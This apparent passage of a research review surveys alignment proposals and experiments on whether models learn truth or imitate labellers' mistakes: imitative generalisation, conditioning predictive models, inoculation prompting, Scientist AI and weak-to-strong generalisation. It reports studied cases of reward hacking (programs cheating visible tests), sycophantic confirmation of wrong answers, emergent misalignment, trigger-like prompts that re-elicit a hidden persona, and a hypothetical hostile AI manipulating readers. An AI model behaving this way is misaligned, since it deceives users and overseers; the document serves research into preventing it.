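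Either method could work as a reading aid. To help a judge label a photograph, two debaters could each quote a few relevant lines of z and argue over what follows if everything in z is true. The judge would need to read only those lines and perhaps some others for context.

Debate also needs z, because some knowledge can't be supported by a short argument. Barnes describes two debaters who disagree about whether to solve a physics problem by considering forces or the conservation of energy. Each claims that their approach worked better on past problems. To check this within the debate, they would have to go through the whole dataset, and do so again whenever a similar claim came up. Imitative generalisation goes through the data once and records in z which approach suits which sort of problem, so the debaters can cite z instead.

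The assistants are also networks, so they could bring back the distribution shift that the scheme is meant to remove. If developers trained an assistant to help people with D and then used it on D', nobody would know whether its help was still good. Christiano proposes training separate assistants for the two sets or a single one on both.

### Text and annotated networks

Barnes considers two forms that z could take, one of which is text. Text is easy to read in small amounts, but it conveys some knowledge poorly. A blind person labelling the photographs from written instructions would need to be told how to go through each image pixel by pixel, calculate where the edges are and combine them into shapes. Sighted people don't need such instructions to recognise dogs, but everyone is in the blind person's position with protein folding, where a network can detect patterns that people have no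 words for and haven't learned to see.

The alternative is a neural network with notes attached. One note might be that neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears, or that the last neuron indicates a husky. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together to get a combination that people consider plausible and that leads them to the right labels. The blind person could run the network and read that it has detected pointed ears, a fluffy coat and a tail, without knowing how it detects edges. The notes could be much shorter than a full written description, and developers could start the search from a network already trained on D.

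The notes also have to be true. If a note described a detector for pointed ears as a detector for boats, people who relied on it would label dogs badly, and the likelihood would fall. But if a note described a snow detector as a husky detector, people would still get every label in D right, so only the human prior could lower the note's score. People who saw that the "husky detector" received no input from the parts that detect ears, tails and fur would be suspicious and give the note a low prior. To notice this, they would need to understand the network's structure well, and Barnes says it isn't clear what kind of notes would make that possible for a large network.

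One problematic hypothesis is "give whatever answer this large network gives", with no explanation. It fits D about as well as any network can, but people who accepted it would again be trusting an unexplained network on D'. Barnes told Filan that the human prior must penalise this hypothesis enough that a more informative one beats it whenever the network has structure people could understand. If the penalty is too small, the search will return the unexplained network. With a large penalty, the search may return a readable hypothesis that fits less well, which would give a developer who cared mainly about performance a reason to use ordinary training instead.

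### The search

Developers improve a neural network using its gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the score. Text has no gradient, since one can't change a word by a small amount. Improving a long book through random edits would take far too much time.

Christiano suggests learning from the way people search. People would write hypotheses or propose changes to existing ones, and developers would train a generative model to imitate them. Such a model turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into text. The search could then make small changes to the numbers and still get sensible hypotheses. This would work only if imitating people's proposals is fairly easy and searching among the codes is no harder than searching for an ordinary network. Christiano finds both quite plausible. He also notes that the networks that predict human judgements only need to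 be accurate near the current z, which might make them much easier to train.

He proposed that if z were trillions of words long, another network could produce any requested part, such as the millionth word, without anyone writing out the rest. He doubted that a single long string of words would work and preferred a tree, in which each entry leads to slightly simpler ones until a person can read them directly.

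About a year later he had largely moved away from this. A trained network's weights are already a compressed version of what can be learned from D, and z only has to match them, so he now expected z to be about the same size as the weights. He also thought z would have to reflect the network's structure to perform as well. This view is close to Barnes's annotated network, and it makes searching for z much like explaining an already trained network.

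### How plausible is a library?

A person labelling a photograph may need only a few lines of z, but the prior applies to all of it. On the simplest reading, the prior of z is the probability that every statement in it is true. If z contains 1,000 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is about 0.00004. If the statements are either all true or all false, it is 0.99. Calculating the prior therefore requires knowing how the statements depend on one another.

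People can think about only a few statements at once, so it would help if they could judge small groups and combine the results. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) discusses why this is difficult. *Notes on Learning the Prior* illustrates the problem with a four-sided die. Suppose z makes three claims about one roll: that it is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 1 or 4. Each claim has a probability of one half. Any two are both true only if the roll is 1, in which case all three are true, and this has a probability of one quarter. If the last claim is changed to "2 or 3", the probabilities for each claim and each pair stay the same, but the three can't all be true. Someone who checked every claim and every pair would find no difference between a z with a one in four chance of being right and one that is certainly wrong. Similar examples exist for larger groups,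 so checking claims in threes or tens wouldn't remove the problem. A dishonest debater could cite the pairs as evidence for a false conclusion about the whole of z.

A statement in z may depend on many others, with no natural way to divide them into independent groups. Irving's example starts with the sentence "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and changes it slightly at each step until it says that ripe tomatoes are red. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, but the first and last are unrelated. A generative model that moved smoothly through its latent codes could produce such a sequence. Bowman and colleagues, whose work the review describes, produced similar sequences with a real network. In one of them, "i can't do it" came directly before "i can do it". If z asserted both, its prior would be zero, however good its other statements were.

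Comparing hypotheses makes the task easier, because the search only requires knowing whether a change improves z. Adding a statement *s* changes the log prior by log p(*s* | z). This is one probability instead of thousands, but it still depends on everything already in z. Assistants could look for the passages that bear most on *s*, but the person would have to trust that the assistants hadn't missed any.

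People may also judge plausibility badly in fields they don't know. Scientists often establish claims that sounded absurd, but they do so by collecting data, which enters the scheme through the likelihood, and they still need a prior to choose among the endless theories that fit. If people had good reason to think a network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it, though they would again be relying on that network's extrapolation, this time by choice.

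### Explanations that people have to use

A simpler scheme would train an oracle (a system that answers questions) to explain each prediction. Developers would reward correct predictions and penalise explanations that sounded suspicious. But the explanation needn't describe how the oracle made the prediction. An oracle could identify huskies by the snow and write that the dog looks like a wolf. It would be right about every photograph in D and its explanations would satisfy everyone, but it would fail on photographs taken on grass.

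In imitative generalisation, people make predictions from z, and z scores well only if those predictions are right. A z that describes a wolf-like dog can't score well by relying on snow, because the labellers would look for the dog. The description therefore has to match how the predictions are made, which isn't true of the oracle's explanations. This constraint is weaker with an annotated network, because people also rely on calculations they can't follow. A misleading note can then still lead to the right labels, as with the snow detector.

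The proposal has more in common with Microscope AI, an idea from the researcher Chris Olah. Developers would train a network, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learnt, and apply that knowledge themselves without deploying the network. They would have no AI agent acting in the world, and they could inspect each concept before relying on it. Barnes mentions an early version of such a tool, OpenAI Microscope, which shows what individual neurons in image networks respond to. The team that built it learnt a lot about dog breeds from using it.

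Microscope AI trains a network and then interprets it, whereas imitative generalisation searches directly among things that people can interpret. Imitative generalisation also provides a way to test whether an interpretation is correct, because people who use a correct one should get the answers in D right. Both approaches need a human-readable version of everything the network knows, which may not exist.

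### Later views of the proposal

In 2020 Christiano hoped the approach could solve the problem of inaccessible information, which he considered one of the largest remaining conceptual obstacles for amplification and debate. He also thought it might fail for fundamental philosophical reasons. Barnes told Filan in April 2021 that they had nothing in mind that "actually seems like it would work", only versions that would do the right thing if they weren't so impractical. Barnes described Christiano as "vaguely optimistic". Barnes saw the central difficulty as finding something that people could understand and that was as easy to optimise as a large neural network.

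In later comments on his own post, Christiano wrote that finding such a representation seemed really hard and might be "just a reframing of the original problem". In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, from May 2021, he turned to his three-step remedy, which doesn't need anyone to read a z. The report on eliciting latent knowledge followed in December and raised the objection that the best predictor may use concepts people don't share.

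Irving also came to think that z would probably end up being the network's weights in some form. He, Shah and Hubinger considered whether the best version of the proposal might turn into debate with cross-examination, in which a judge can question a saved copy of a debater that hasn't seen the later arguments. Irving wrote out the case for this but didn't quite believe it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the proposal may instead collapse into Microscope AI, and its author was unsure whether to keep working on the theory or switch to interpretability.

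In a reply to that review, Irving doubted that any tool could convey a model's statistical knowledge to people without simplifying it. He saw two ways for the result to be safe. The simplified version might be close enough to what the model knows that the difference falls within a safety margin. Otherwise, someone would have to solve a problem like eliciting latent knowledge and restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

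## Telling the model how its labels were made

Imitative generalisation needs people to read what a model has learnt, which may be impossible for a large network. A less demanding approach assumes that the model will work out how its labels were made, as it might infer the three-minute limit from a run of marks. Developers describe the labelling process in the training data, then describe a better process when they use the model. The summary-checking company could start each training example with "marked by a contractor in three minutes" and each real question with "marked by an expert with unlimited time". The model might still be a human simulator, but the company would be asking it to simulate the expert instead of the contractor.

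### Choosing whom to predict

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops a general version of this idea. It examines what one could safely do with a very good predictor if nobody had solved the problem of eliciting its latent knowledge. It compares the process that collects training text to a camera pointed at the world. The model predicts what the camera would show next, and conditioning the model (giving it a description to continue from) changes which part of the world it predicts.

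Researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there is unfortunately no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center) before the title, the model wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. Adding the report name changed what the model attempted, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the second text was the best the model could produce.

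A description of how labels were made is itself text, so the words "marked by an expert" can appear in a file whether or not an expert marked anything. The model has to infer what led to those words being there. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, because developers can condition the model on the text it sees but not directly on the facts behind that text. They suggest attaching the source and date to training documents and committing to keep these details accurate. Developers could then use invented details after training, since the model would have learnt that such details are reliable in its data. But the model might identify an unlikely description as a prompt, and predict how a person would continue writing that prompt.

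The request can also change what kind of author the model predicts. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was probably played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, a model asked for unusually good research may predict that an AI wrote it. One GPT-3.5 model ended its article about the future of AI by crediting it to "an AI writer".

To see why this worried them, suppose a developer conditions on a brilliant paper that human researchers have a one in a million chance of writing this year. Suppose also that the model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to a hostile AI already existing, and that such an AI would certainly write such a paper to manipulate its readers. Given the paper, the hostile AI is then about a hundred times as probable an author as the researchers. Asking for a more impressive paper would make the odds worse.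 Hubinger and colleagues discuss the option of using conditioning only for work that people might plausibly have produced.

### Requesting the fault

Inoculation prompting describes what is wrong with the training answers by asking for it. Developers leave the answers as they are and change the prompts:

1. Identify a fault that the training answers share.
2. Add an instruction to each training prompt that requests the fault.
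3. Fine-tune the model on the changed prompts and the original answers.
4. Remove the instruction when using the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. A GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on these answers used both Spanish and capitals on other questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, it later answered in ordinary lower-case Spanish.

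Their explanation is that the instruction makes the fault less surprising. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The prediction penalty falls from 4.6 to 0.1, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish more in general. The instruction's meaning matters, as this explanation would suggest. In an experiment with insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors worked, while a similarly worded one that mentioned only writing code did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, although a similar test with "Alice" and capitals was less successful.

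The same explanation applies to a model's character, as with the insecure code that users requested for teaching. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that normally cause emergent misalignment. In one of them, the assistant only expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction nearly eliminated broad misalignment for all three, but the models still learnt the narrow behaviour in the data.

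In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four faults. One experiment resembles the company's problem with short memos. A small model learnt from conversations in which a user proposes the answer to a maths problem and the assistant praises the user and confirms it. The user was always right in training, so the data fitted honest checking and flattery equally well. After ordinary training, the model often confirmed wrong answers. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts made this less common, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the instruction's effect.

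Another experiment trained the model on programs that cheat by passing the one visible test without solving the problem. Even when all the training programs cheated, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training under two of the four inoculation prompts, perhaps because it still learnt the syntax. The remaining experiments used restaurant reviews, in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score, and rude replies on an internet forum.

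Wichers and colleagues also looked for a way to choose the instruction. Instructions that produced more of the fault before training generally protected better against it when used in training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. The rule failed for a model that didn't yet follow instructions.

### When the fault comes back

Wichers and colleagues report that inoculation may weaken as training continues, possibly because training overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave on request. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes a harder dataset of realistic cheating, on which none of the prompts its author tried cleanly reduced misalignment.

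A more basic difficulty is that the model may learn to misbehave whenever a prompt resembles the instruction. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could still make an inoculated model broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

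They also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that match Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, 31% of the model's replies to a question about its name contained "Hitler". They trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction at test time, seven of these gave the name at most 1% of the time. Repeating the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often led models to give the name. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only when the test prompt's wording was very close to that of the training prompt.

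The method works better when the training answers come from the model itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, about 22% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when another model had written the false answers, and about 12% when GPT-4.1 had written them. With its own answers, prompts that were harmless or meant the opposite no longer had any effect. Using a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

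This matters because reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers, and Anthropic has used inoculation prompts in that setting. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that ordinary training on human feedback had left one Anthropic model well behaved in chat but misaligned in programming. Anthropic then told the model during training that cheating on its tasks was allowed. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's result that this substantially reduced emergent misalignment, but they warn that some may remain and appear only in response to cues that nobody has tested.

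Later work tried to control these cues. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training and uses an invented word to mark the bad material. Every new prompt containing the word raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the word often did too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a trigger the model has learnt, and tests further training to make the model give its normal answers even when the prompt is present.

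### Describing the grader

Inoculation separates bad training answers from the model's ordinary behaviour. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) propose evaluation-conditioned training, in a paper of that name, which aims to teach the model how answers vary with the quality of the grader. Each training prompt describes whoever produced or judged the answer. When the model is used, the prompt describes a better grader than any in training.

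Harris and colleagues' first experiment tested political bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered pairs of prompts that asked for opposite sides of an issue, using four editorial profiles that ranged from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. It gave weaker answers to prompts from the side the profile opposed. Harris and colleagues fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 3,150 of these pairs. They trained one version without labels, another with the correct profile for each answer, and a control with the profiles in random order. They then asked for answers from an "UNBIASED" perspective, a label that never appeared in training, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 1,350 new pairs.

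The second experiment rewarded Qwen2.5 7B for checking one-digit sums. The model saw a sum and a user's answer, and replied that the user was correct or incorrect. Half the users' answers were wrong. The label gave the grader's "suggestibility", meaning how much the grader rewarded agreement with wrong answers. Labels ranged from 33% to 100% in training and were 0% in the final test.

| | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Before fine-tuning |
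|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed pairs | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Refused political prompts | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| Wrong sums accepted | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Sums judged correctly | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

Shuffling the labels tests whether mentioning political perspectives is enough to make a model more balanced. The control uses the same descriptions equally often, but they provide no information about the answers that follow. The control model didn't improve in either experiment, so the benefit depended on matching each label to the right answer.

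It is still unclear what the model learnt from the match. In the political experiment, the label named the profile under which Claude had written the answer, so the model could have treated it as an instruction about style. "UNBIASED" came with a description of the desired result, which was to present all perspectives with equal rigour. The original model could already follow this description well, scoring 82.0%. Fine-tuning without labels lowered its score by 32.2 percentage points, and correct labels prevented a little under half of that loss. A developer would accept the remaining loss only if the model learnt something useful from the biased data. The fall in refusals may be an example, but the experiment didn't test for others.

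The AI judge, Haiku, belongs to the same model family as Sonnet, so it may give higher scores to prose like that in the training data. Harris and colleagues therefore treat the political results as showing only the direction of the effect. A bias towards such prose would not easily explain the gap between the models trained with correct and shuffled labels, because both trained on the same answers. It also can't explain why the original Llama model scored highest, since that model had not learnt to write like Claude. A more serious limitation is that Haiku was the only judge of even-handedness. If it misses some kinds of slant, the scores won't reflect them, and human judges would be needed to check for this.

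The results for sums varied much more between runs. In six of the nine runs with correct labels, the model learnt to use them, while in the other three it kept agreeing as before. The share of wrong sums accepted had a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points. That share appears to be a proportion of all the sums, so the original model's 47.4% means it accepted nearly every wrong answer.

The reward scheme makes the improvement less surprising. When the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and the label showed *s* as a percentage of 1.5. Honesty therefore earned more whenever the label was below 67%, which was true of about half the training examples. The model had to extend a pattern from labels of 33% and above to a label of 0%, but it had already trained on many examples that rewarded honesty.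 Without informative labels, both replies to a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, so the reward gave the model no reason to stop agreeing. Harris and colleagues also chose which saved version of each model to keep by testing it at a label of 17%, which was outside the training range, so they had already used the held-out range to select the models before the final test.

### A grader the model has never met

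The method is most useful when the ideal grader is better than anyone the company can hire, but that is also when the model has the least evidence about what such a grader would do. Harris and colleagues expect models to treat the description partly as information in its own right and partly as a cue to recall what they know about real graders. They are uncertain whether a model would discount an implausible description.

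Suppose the company labels each mark with the reading time. Contractors with three minutes miss most late errors, those with thirty minutes miss some, and experts with two hours miss very few. A model could extend this trend to a grader with unlimited time who misses none. Now suppose a summary claims that a bridge can carry a certain load. Measurements in the report show that it can't, but none of the company's graders can do the calculation. More reading time never helped anyone catch such an error in training. The trend is therefore equally consistent with a grader who knows the answer and one who reads every page and still approves the summary. The Alignment Research Center raised the same objection to training on increasingly careful judges.

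A model may also doubt the label. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one grader in a thousand is ideal, and that companies describe all of them as ideal, along with one in twenty ordinary graders. A grader described as ideal is then about fifty times more likely to be ordinary than ideal, so the model should mostly predict an ordinary grader's mistakes. If companies describe only one ordinary grader in 10,000 as ideal, the odds become about 10 to 1 in favour of an ideal grader. This supports the advice to keep descriptions accurate in training. But a model that has seen accurate labels such as "three minutes" and "two hours" might still doubt that the company could find someone who never makes mistakes.

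Neither experiment tests this problem, because the models were asked to satisfy graders whose judgments were easy to predict. Llama had a description of balanced writing, and Qwen only needed to add two small numbers.

### Separating what people say from what is true

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal avoids having to imagine an ideal speaker. It is based on the distinction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) between whether X is true, which interests us more, and whether someone would say X. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more technical account.

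The first step would be to rewrite the training data. An ordinary document that states X would become a record that a certain author wrote X, with the source and date. This record is true even if X is false, so the model can learn from it without accepting X. Only measurements, completed computations and proven statements would be entered as plain facts.

A component of the model called the Explainer then proposes statements that might explain what the author wrote in these records. One of these must always be "X is true", and others might concern the author's motives or knowledge. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training favours probabilities that fit the data as a whole. To find out whether X is true, a user asks for the probability of "X is true", not the probability that someone would say it.

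For the company, the record would be that a contractor marked a summary "accurate". Suppose 70% of summaries are accurate and the inaccurate ones all contain late errors. Both hurried and careful labellers pass an accurate summary with probability 0.98. As in the earlier example, a hurried labeller passes a late error with probability 0.90 and a careful one with probability 0.05. If the labeller was hurried, the probability that the summary is accurate after an "accurate" mark is

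(0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 0.72

The mark has barely changed the initial 0.70. If the labeller was careful, the same calculation gives about 0.98. The model can also predict that a hurried labeller will pass a random summary about 96% of the time. It therefore keeps its prediction of what the labeller will do separate from its estimate of the summary's quality.

People never score the Predictor's answers about unobserved facts by whether they agree with those answers. This removes the direct reward for simulation in Friedl and colleagues' theorem, but the answers aren't scored for truth either. The variable named "X is true" might track whether careful readers would accept X rather than whether X is true, which would explain the records equally well wherever careful readers all make the same mistake.

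Bengio and colleagues reply that measurements and proofs teach the model how plain factual statements behave, and that a single fact can explain many people's claims more simply than a separate account of each person can. They assume that the model will tend to favor these simpler explanations, and that the distinction between facts and claims will carry over to subjects with few direct measurements. They say both assumptions need empirical support. For the bridge's load, the approach would be most convincing if the data included many other loads that engineers had measured directly.

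Much of the system also remains to be built. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but give no algorithm for it. They acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network might encode beliefs that the Explainer can't put into words. Their formal results on accuracy describe what happens as data and computation grow without limit.

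### Incentives that nobody declared

All three methods are easiest to apply when the company knows what is wrong with its labels. It knows its own time limit and pay rates, but may not know that labellers leave late errors unmarked to please a reviewer.

Inoculation prompting requires developers to name the fault, which Wichers and colleagues list among its main limitations. If the company asks for marks based on the first page, it may still train the model to please reviewers. A partial description can sometimes be enough, though. Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. An instruction that mentioned unusual behaviour in response to an unusual phrase largely prevented this, even though it didn't give the phrase. An instruction that mentioned unusual behaviour but no trigger was much less effective. The company might therefore protect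 its model by saying that the marks depend on who reviews them, even if it doesn't know how. A wrong guess may do little harm, since Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they inoculated against faults that the data didn't contain, although one such model became worse at following instructions.

In evaluation-conditioned training, a hidden incentive can carry over to the model's predictions about the ideal grader. If every grader in training wants the same reviewer's approval, the model has no example of a grader who doesn't, and it may predict that a grader with unlimited time would want that approval too. The result could be worse if the incentive varies with the label. Suppose the company's contractors have three minutes and no stake in the product, while its experts have two hours and a bonus that depends on an early launch. The experts catch more errors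 overall but overlook those that would delay the launch. If the labels record only time, the model may learn that graders with more time are more lenient about such errors, and predict that a grader with unlimited time would be even more lenient.

Scientist AI is better suited to handling an unknown motive, because the Explainer can propose one that nobody recorded. If experts' marks become harsher after the launch, a bonus would help explain the change, and the model could give the earlier marks less weight. But it needs variation like this, or direct measurements that contradict the marks, just as it does to tell haste from approval-seeking. Bengio and colleagues also require that nobody has selected the data to mislead the model, so their argument would not cover a company that deletes the marks its managers dislike.

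## What experiments show about which rule a model learns

Optimists and pessimists disagree partly about whether a network becomes the honest reporter or the human simulator when the labels fit both. Researchers can measure this, and experiments since 2023 have come close to doing so, though few test it directly.

### What a fair test needs

The summary-checking company could test which rule its own model learns. It would first train the model on short memos, where the labellers' marks are right. It would then take long reports with correct summaries and change one figure in each summary, such as 60 million to 40 million, so that only the table on page nine reveals the error. Having planted the errors itself, the company would know which summaries are wrong, and that labellers would miss the errors because of the three-minute limit it set. When tested on these reports, an honest reporter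 would catch the errors and a human simulator would pass them.

The company should also check that the model can find such errors, for example by training a second copy on correct marks for long reports. If that copy misses them too, the first copy may have answered "accurate" because it couldn't find them. A yes-or-no question can also mislead, because a confused model that marked at random would match the labellers on half the altered reports. Asking what the bridge cost would be better. An honest reporter would answer 60 million and a simulator 40 million, while a confused model might give some other figure.

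Christiano's 2021 proposal for testing whether honesty generalises is similar. Researchers would train a model on questions that people answer correctly, then test it on questions that only a very thorough analysis gets right, using that analysis just to score the model. Even if the model did well, they would still be extrapolating if they applied the result to questions that people never get right.

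Many published experiments depart from this design by leaving the labeller's mistakes in the training data. They test whether a network copies those mistakes when copying lowers its training penalty, as in the calculation about the company's 100 late errors. This is a harder test than Christiano's, so a network that fails it might still have answered honestly if it had been trained on clean labels.

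### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human labeller with a small language model, the teacher, and trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's answers. They also had the correct answers, so they could count how many of the teacher's mistakes the student repeated. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

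They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that perfectly simulates the teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

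On 22 language benchmarks, students almost always beat their teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% when the teacher was close to them in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer, the task companies use to build the reward for training assistants. EleutherAI found the same general effect in open models on 21 language datasets, although most of its attempts to strengthen the effect failed.

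The students still copied some mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher only as often as the teacher was right, but these students often agreed noticeably more than that. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the preference task often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, a student trained this way would imitate its teacher perfectly. This is consistent with Christiano's argument that accumulating mistakes eventually produce a simulator.

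Other results support the optimistic view. Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the largest student and smallest teacher, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. Larger students also copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although Christiano's argument suggests that a more capable model should be better at predicting a labeller's mistakes.

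Burns and colleagues warn that this trend may not hold for human labellers. Pretraining text contains a lot about how people think and err, and probably very little about how a small network errs, so a hurried person may be much easier for a model to simulate than a small network. The text also contains many examples of people doing such tasks well, so the right answers may be easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be. A test on images partly addresses this second concern. The students had learnt from unlabelled pictures, and they still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap when an older network taught them.

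### Random mistakes and mistakes with a pattern

Burns and colleagues also tested teachers that are easy to simulate. They trained simple classifiers on a large model's internal representation of science questions. The teacher could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could in principle reproduce its answers exactly. These students hardly improved on their teachers. Students trained instead on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's accuracy, became substantially more accurate than their labels.

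The result with random errors does not help distinguish the two rules. Suppose labellers flip three marks in ten at random. An accurate summary then has a 0.7 probability of being marked "accurate". A student that simulates these labellers perfectly and gives the most probable mark is therefore always right, as an honest reporter with the same information would be. Random mistakes only increase the number of labels the company needs.

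The researchers also tested mistakes that followed a simple pattern. In one version, they flipped the labels of the longest questions, so the errors resembled those the three-minute reader makes on the longest documents. The student learnt this pattern much faster than it learnt a small model's mistakes. In the most extreme version, each question ended with a sentence giving the teacher's answer, so the student could match the teacher's labels by repeating that answer. The average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the same tasks without the added sentence. With the confidence term, these figures rose to 0.046 and about 0.8.

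These experiments favour the pessimists on labels with systematic errors, because the students imitated most closely when imitation was easiest. An online essay also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* gives a general reason to expect this. Theory suggests that a student surpasses its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making further errors, but a strong enough student should eventually be able to fit those mistakes. The size trend that Burns and colleagues found points the other way, but it covers only students that had little chance to learn about their teachers beforehand.

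A labeller's accuracy therefore only partly determines their value. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%, and looks for the explanation in what each knows that the other doesn't. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical student that absorbs only the part of a teacher's error that it can represent. For such a student, deciding how much to trust each teacher from the teachers' errors alone can be arbitrarily worse than the best choice, because it ignores what the student can represent. For the company, an expert who makes few mistakes but always excuses the same client might do more harm than a careless labeller who makes more mistakes, but at random.

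The company could also try to filter its labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a filter on a model's internal activity to decide which of a weak teacher's labels to trust. It cites earlier evidence that confident wrong labels do much more damage when the test cases differ from the training cases. Filtering would reduce this damage only if the model's internal activity differs between a labeller's mistakes and correct answers.

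### Alice, Bob and the model's own knowledge

A model that has learnt to copy someone's mistakes may still represent the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that did both. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions, making 96 "quirky" models. The training answers were correct when the prompt mentioned Alice, but followed a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

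The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. On Alice's questions, "is this true?" and "will the model call this true?" have the same answer, so a probe could learn to track either. This is a small version of the choice between an honest reporter and a human simulator. Applying the probe to Bob's questions shows which one it learnt.

Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Some probes on later layers tracked the model's output instead.

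The experiment supports the optimists' view that the truth can remain available inside a network that outputs something else. However, the probes were trained on flawless labels, and someone who chose the wrong layer might have found a simulator instead. The truth was also harder to extract when the questions were phrased in many different ways. For one model, Mistral 7B, average recovery across probing methods fell from 0.63 to 0.41. Bob's errors also follow fixed rules, whereas a paid labeller's errors may depend on the deadline, the reviewer and the client.

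### From easy questions to hard ones

The company's plan to train only on short memos assumes that correct labels on easy cases will teach a model to handle hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this assumption by training models on easy chess puzzles labelled with the correct moves. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a difficulty rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as before the training or slightly worse. These failures alone don't suggest simulation, because the models may have been unable to find the right moves. The researchers could have looked for simulation by checking whether the wrong moves were ones that weak players choose.

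Later results conflict on how well easy data prepares a model for hard questions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes one study in which easy training data worked almost as well as hard data on hard tests, and others in which the hardest examples produced most of the gains. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain fine-tuning on example answers. But training gave almost no benefit, and sometimes did harm, when the same procedure appeared in a different form. By analogy, a checker trained on memos might handle longer text but fail when the cost of the bridge appears only in a diagram.

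A test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* is closer to the choice between truth and opinion. A model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. The researchers tried prompts and probes that used either no correct labels or only labels for a much easier task. The character's opinion lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Adding punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2.

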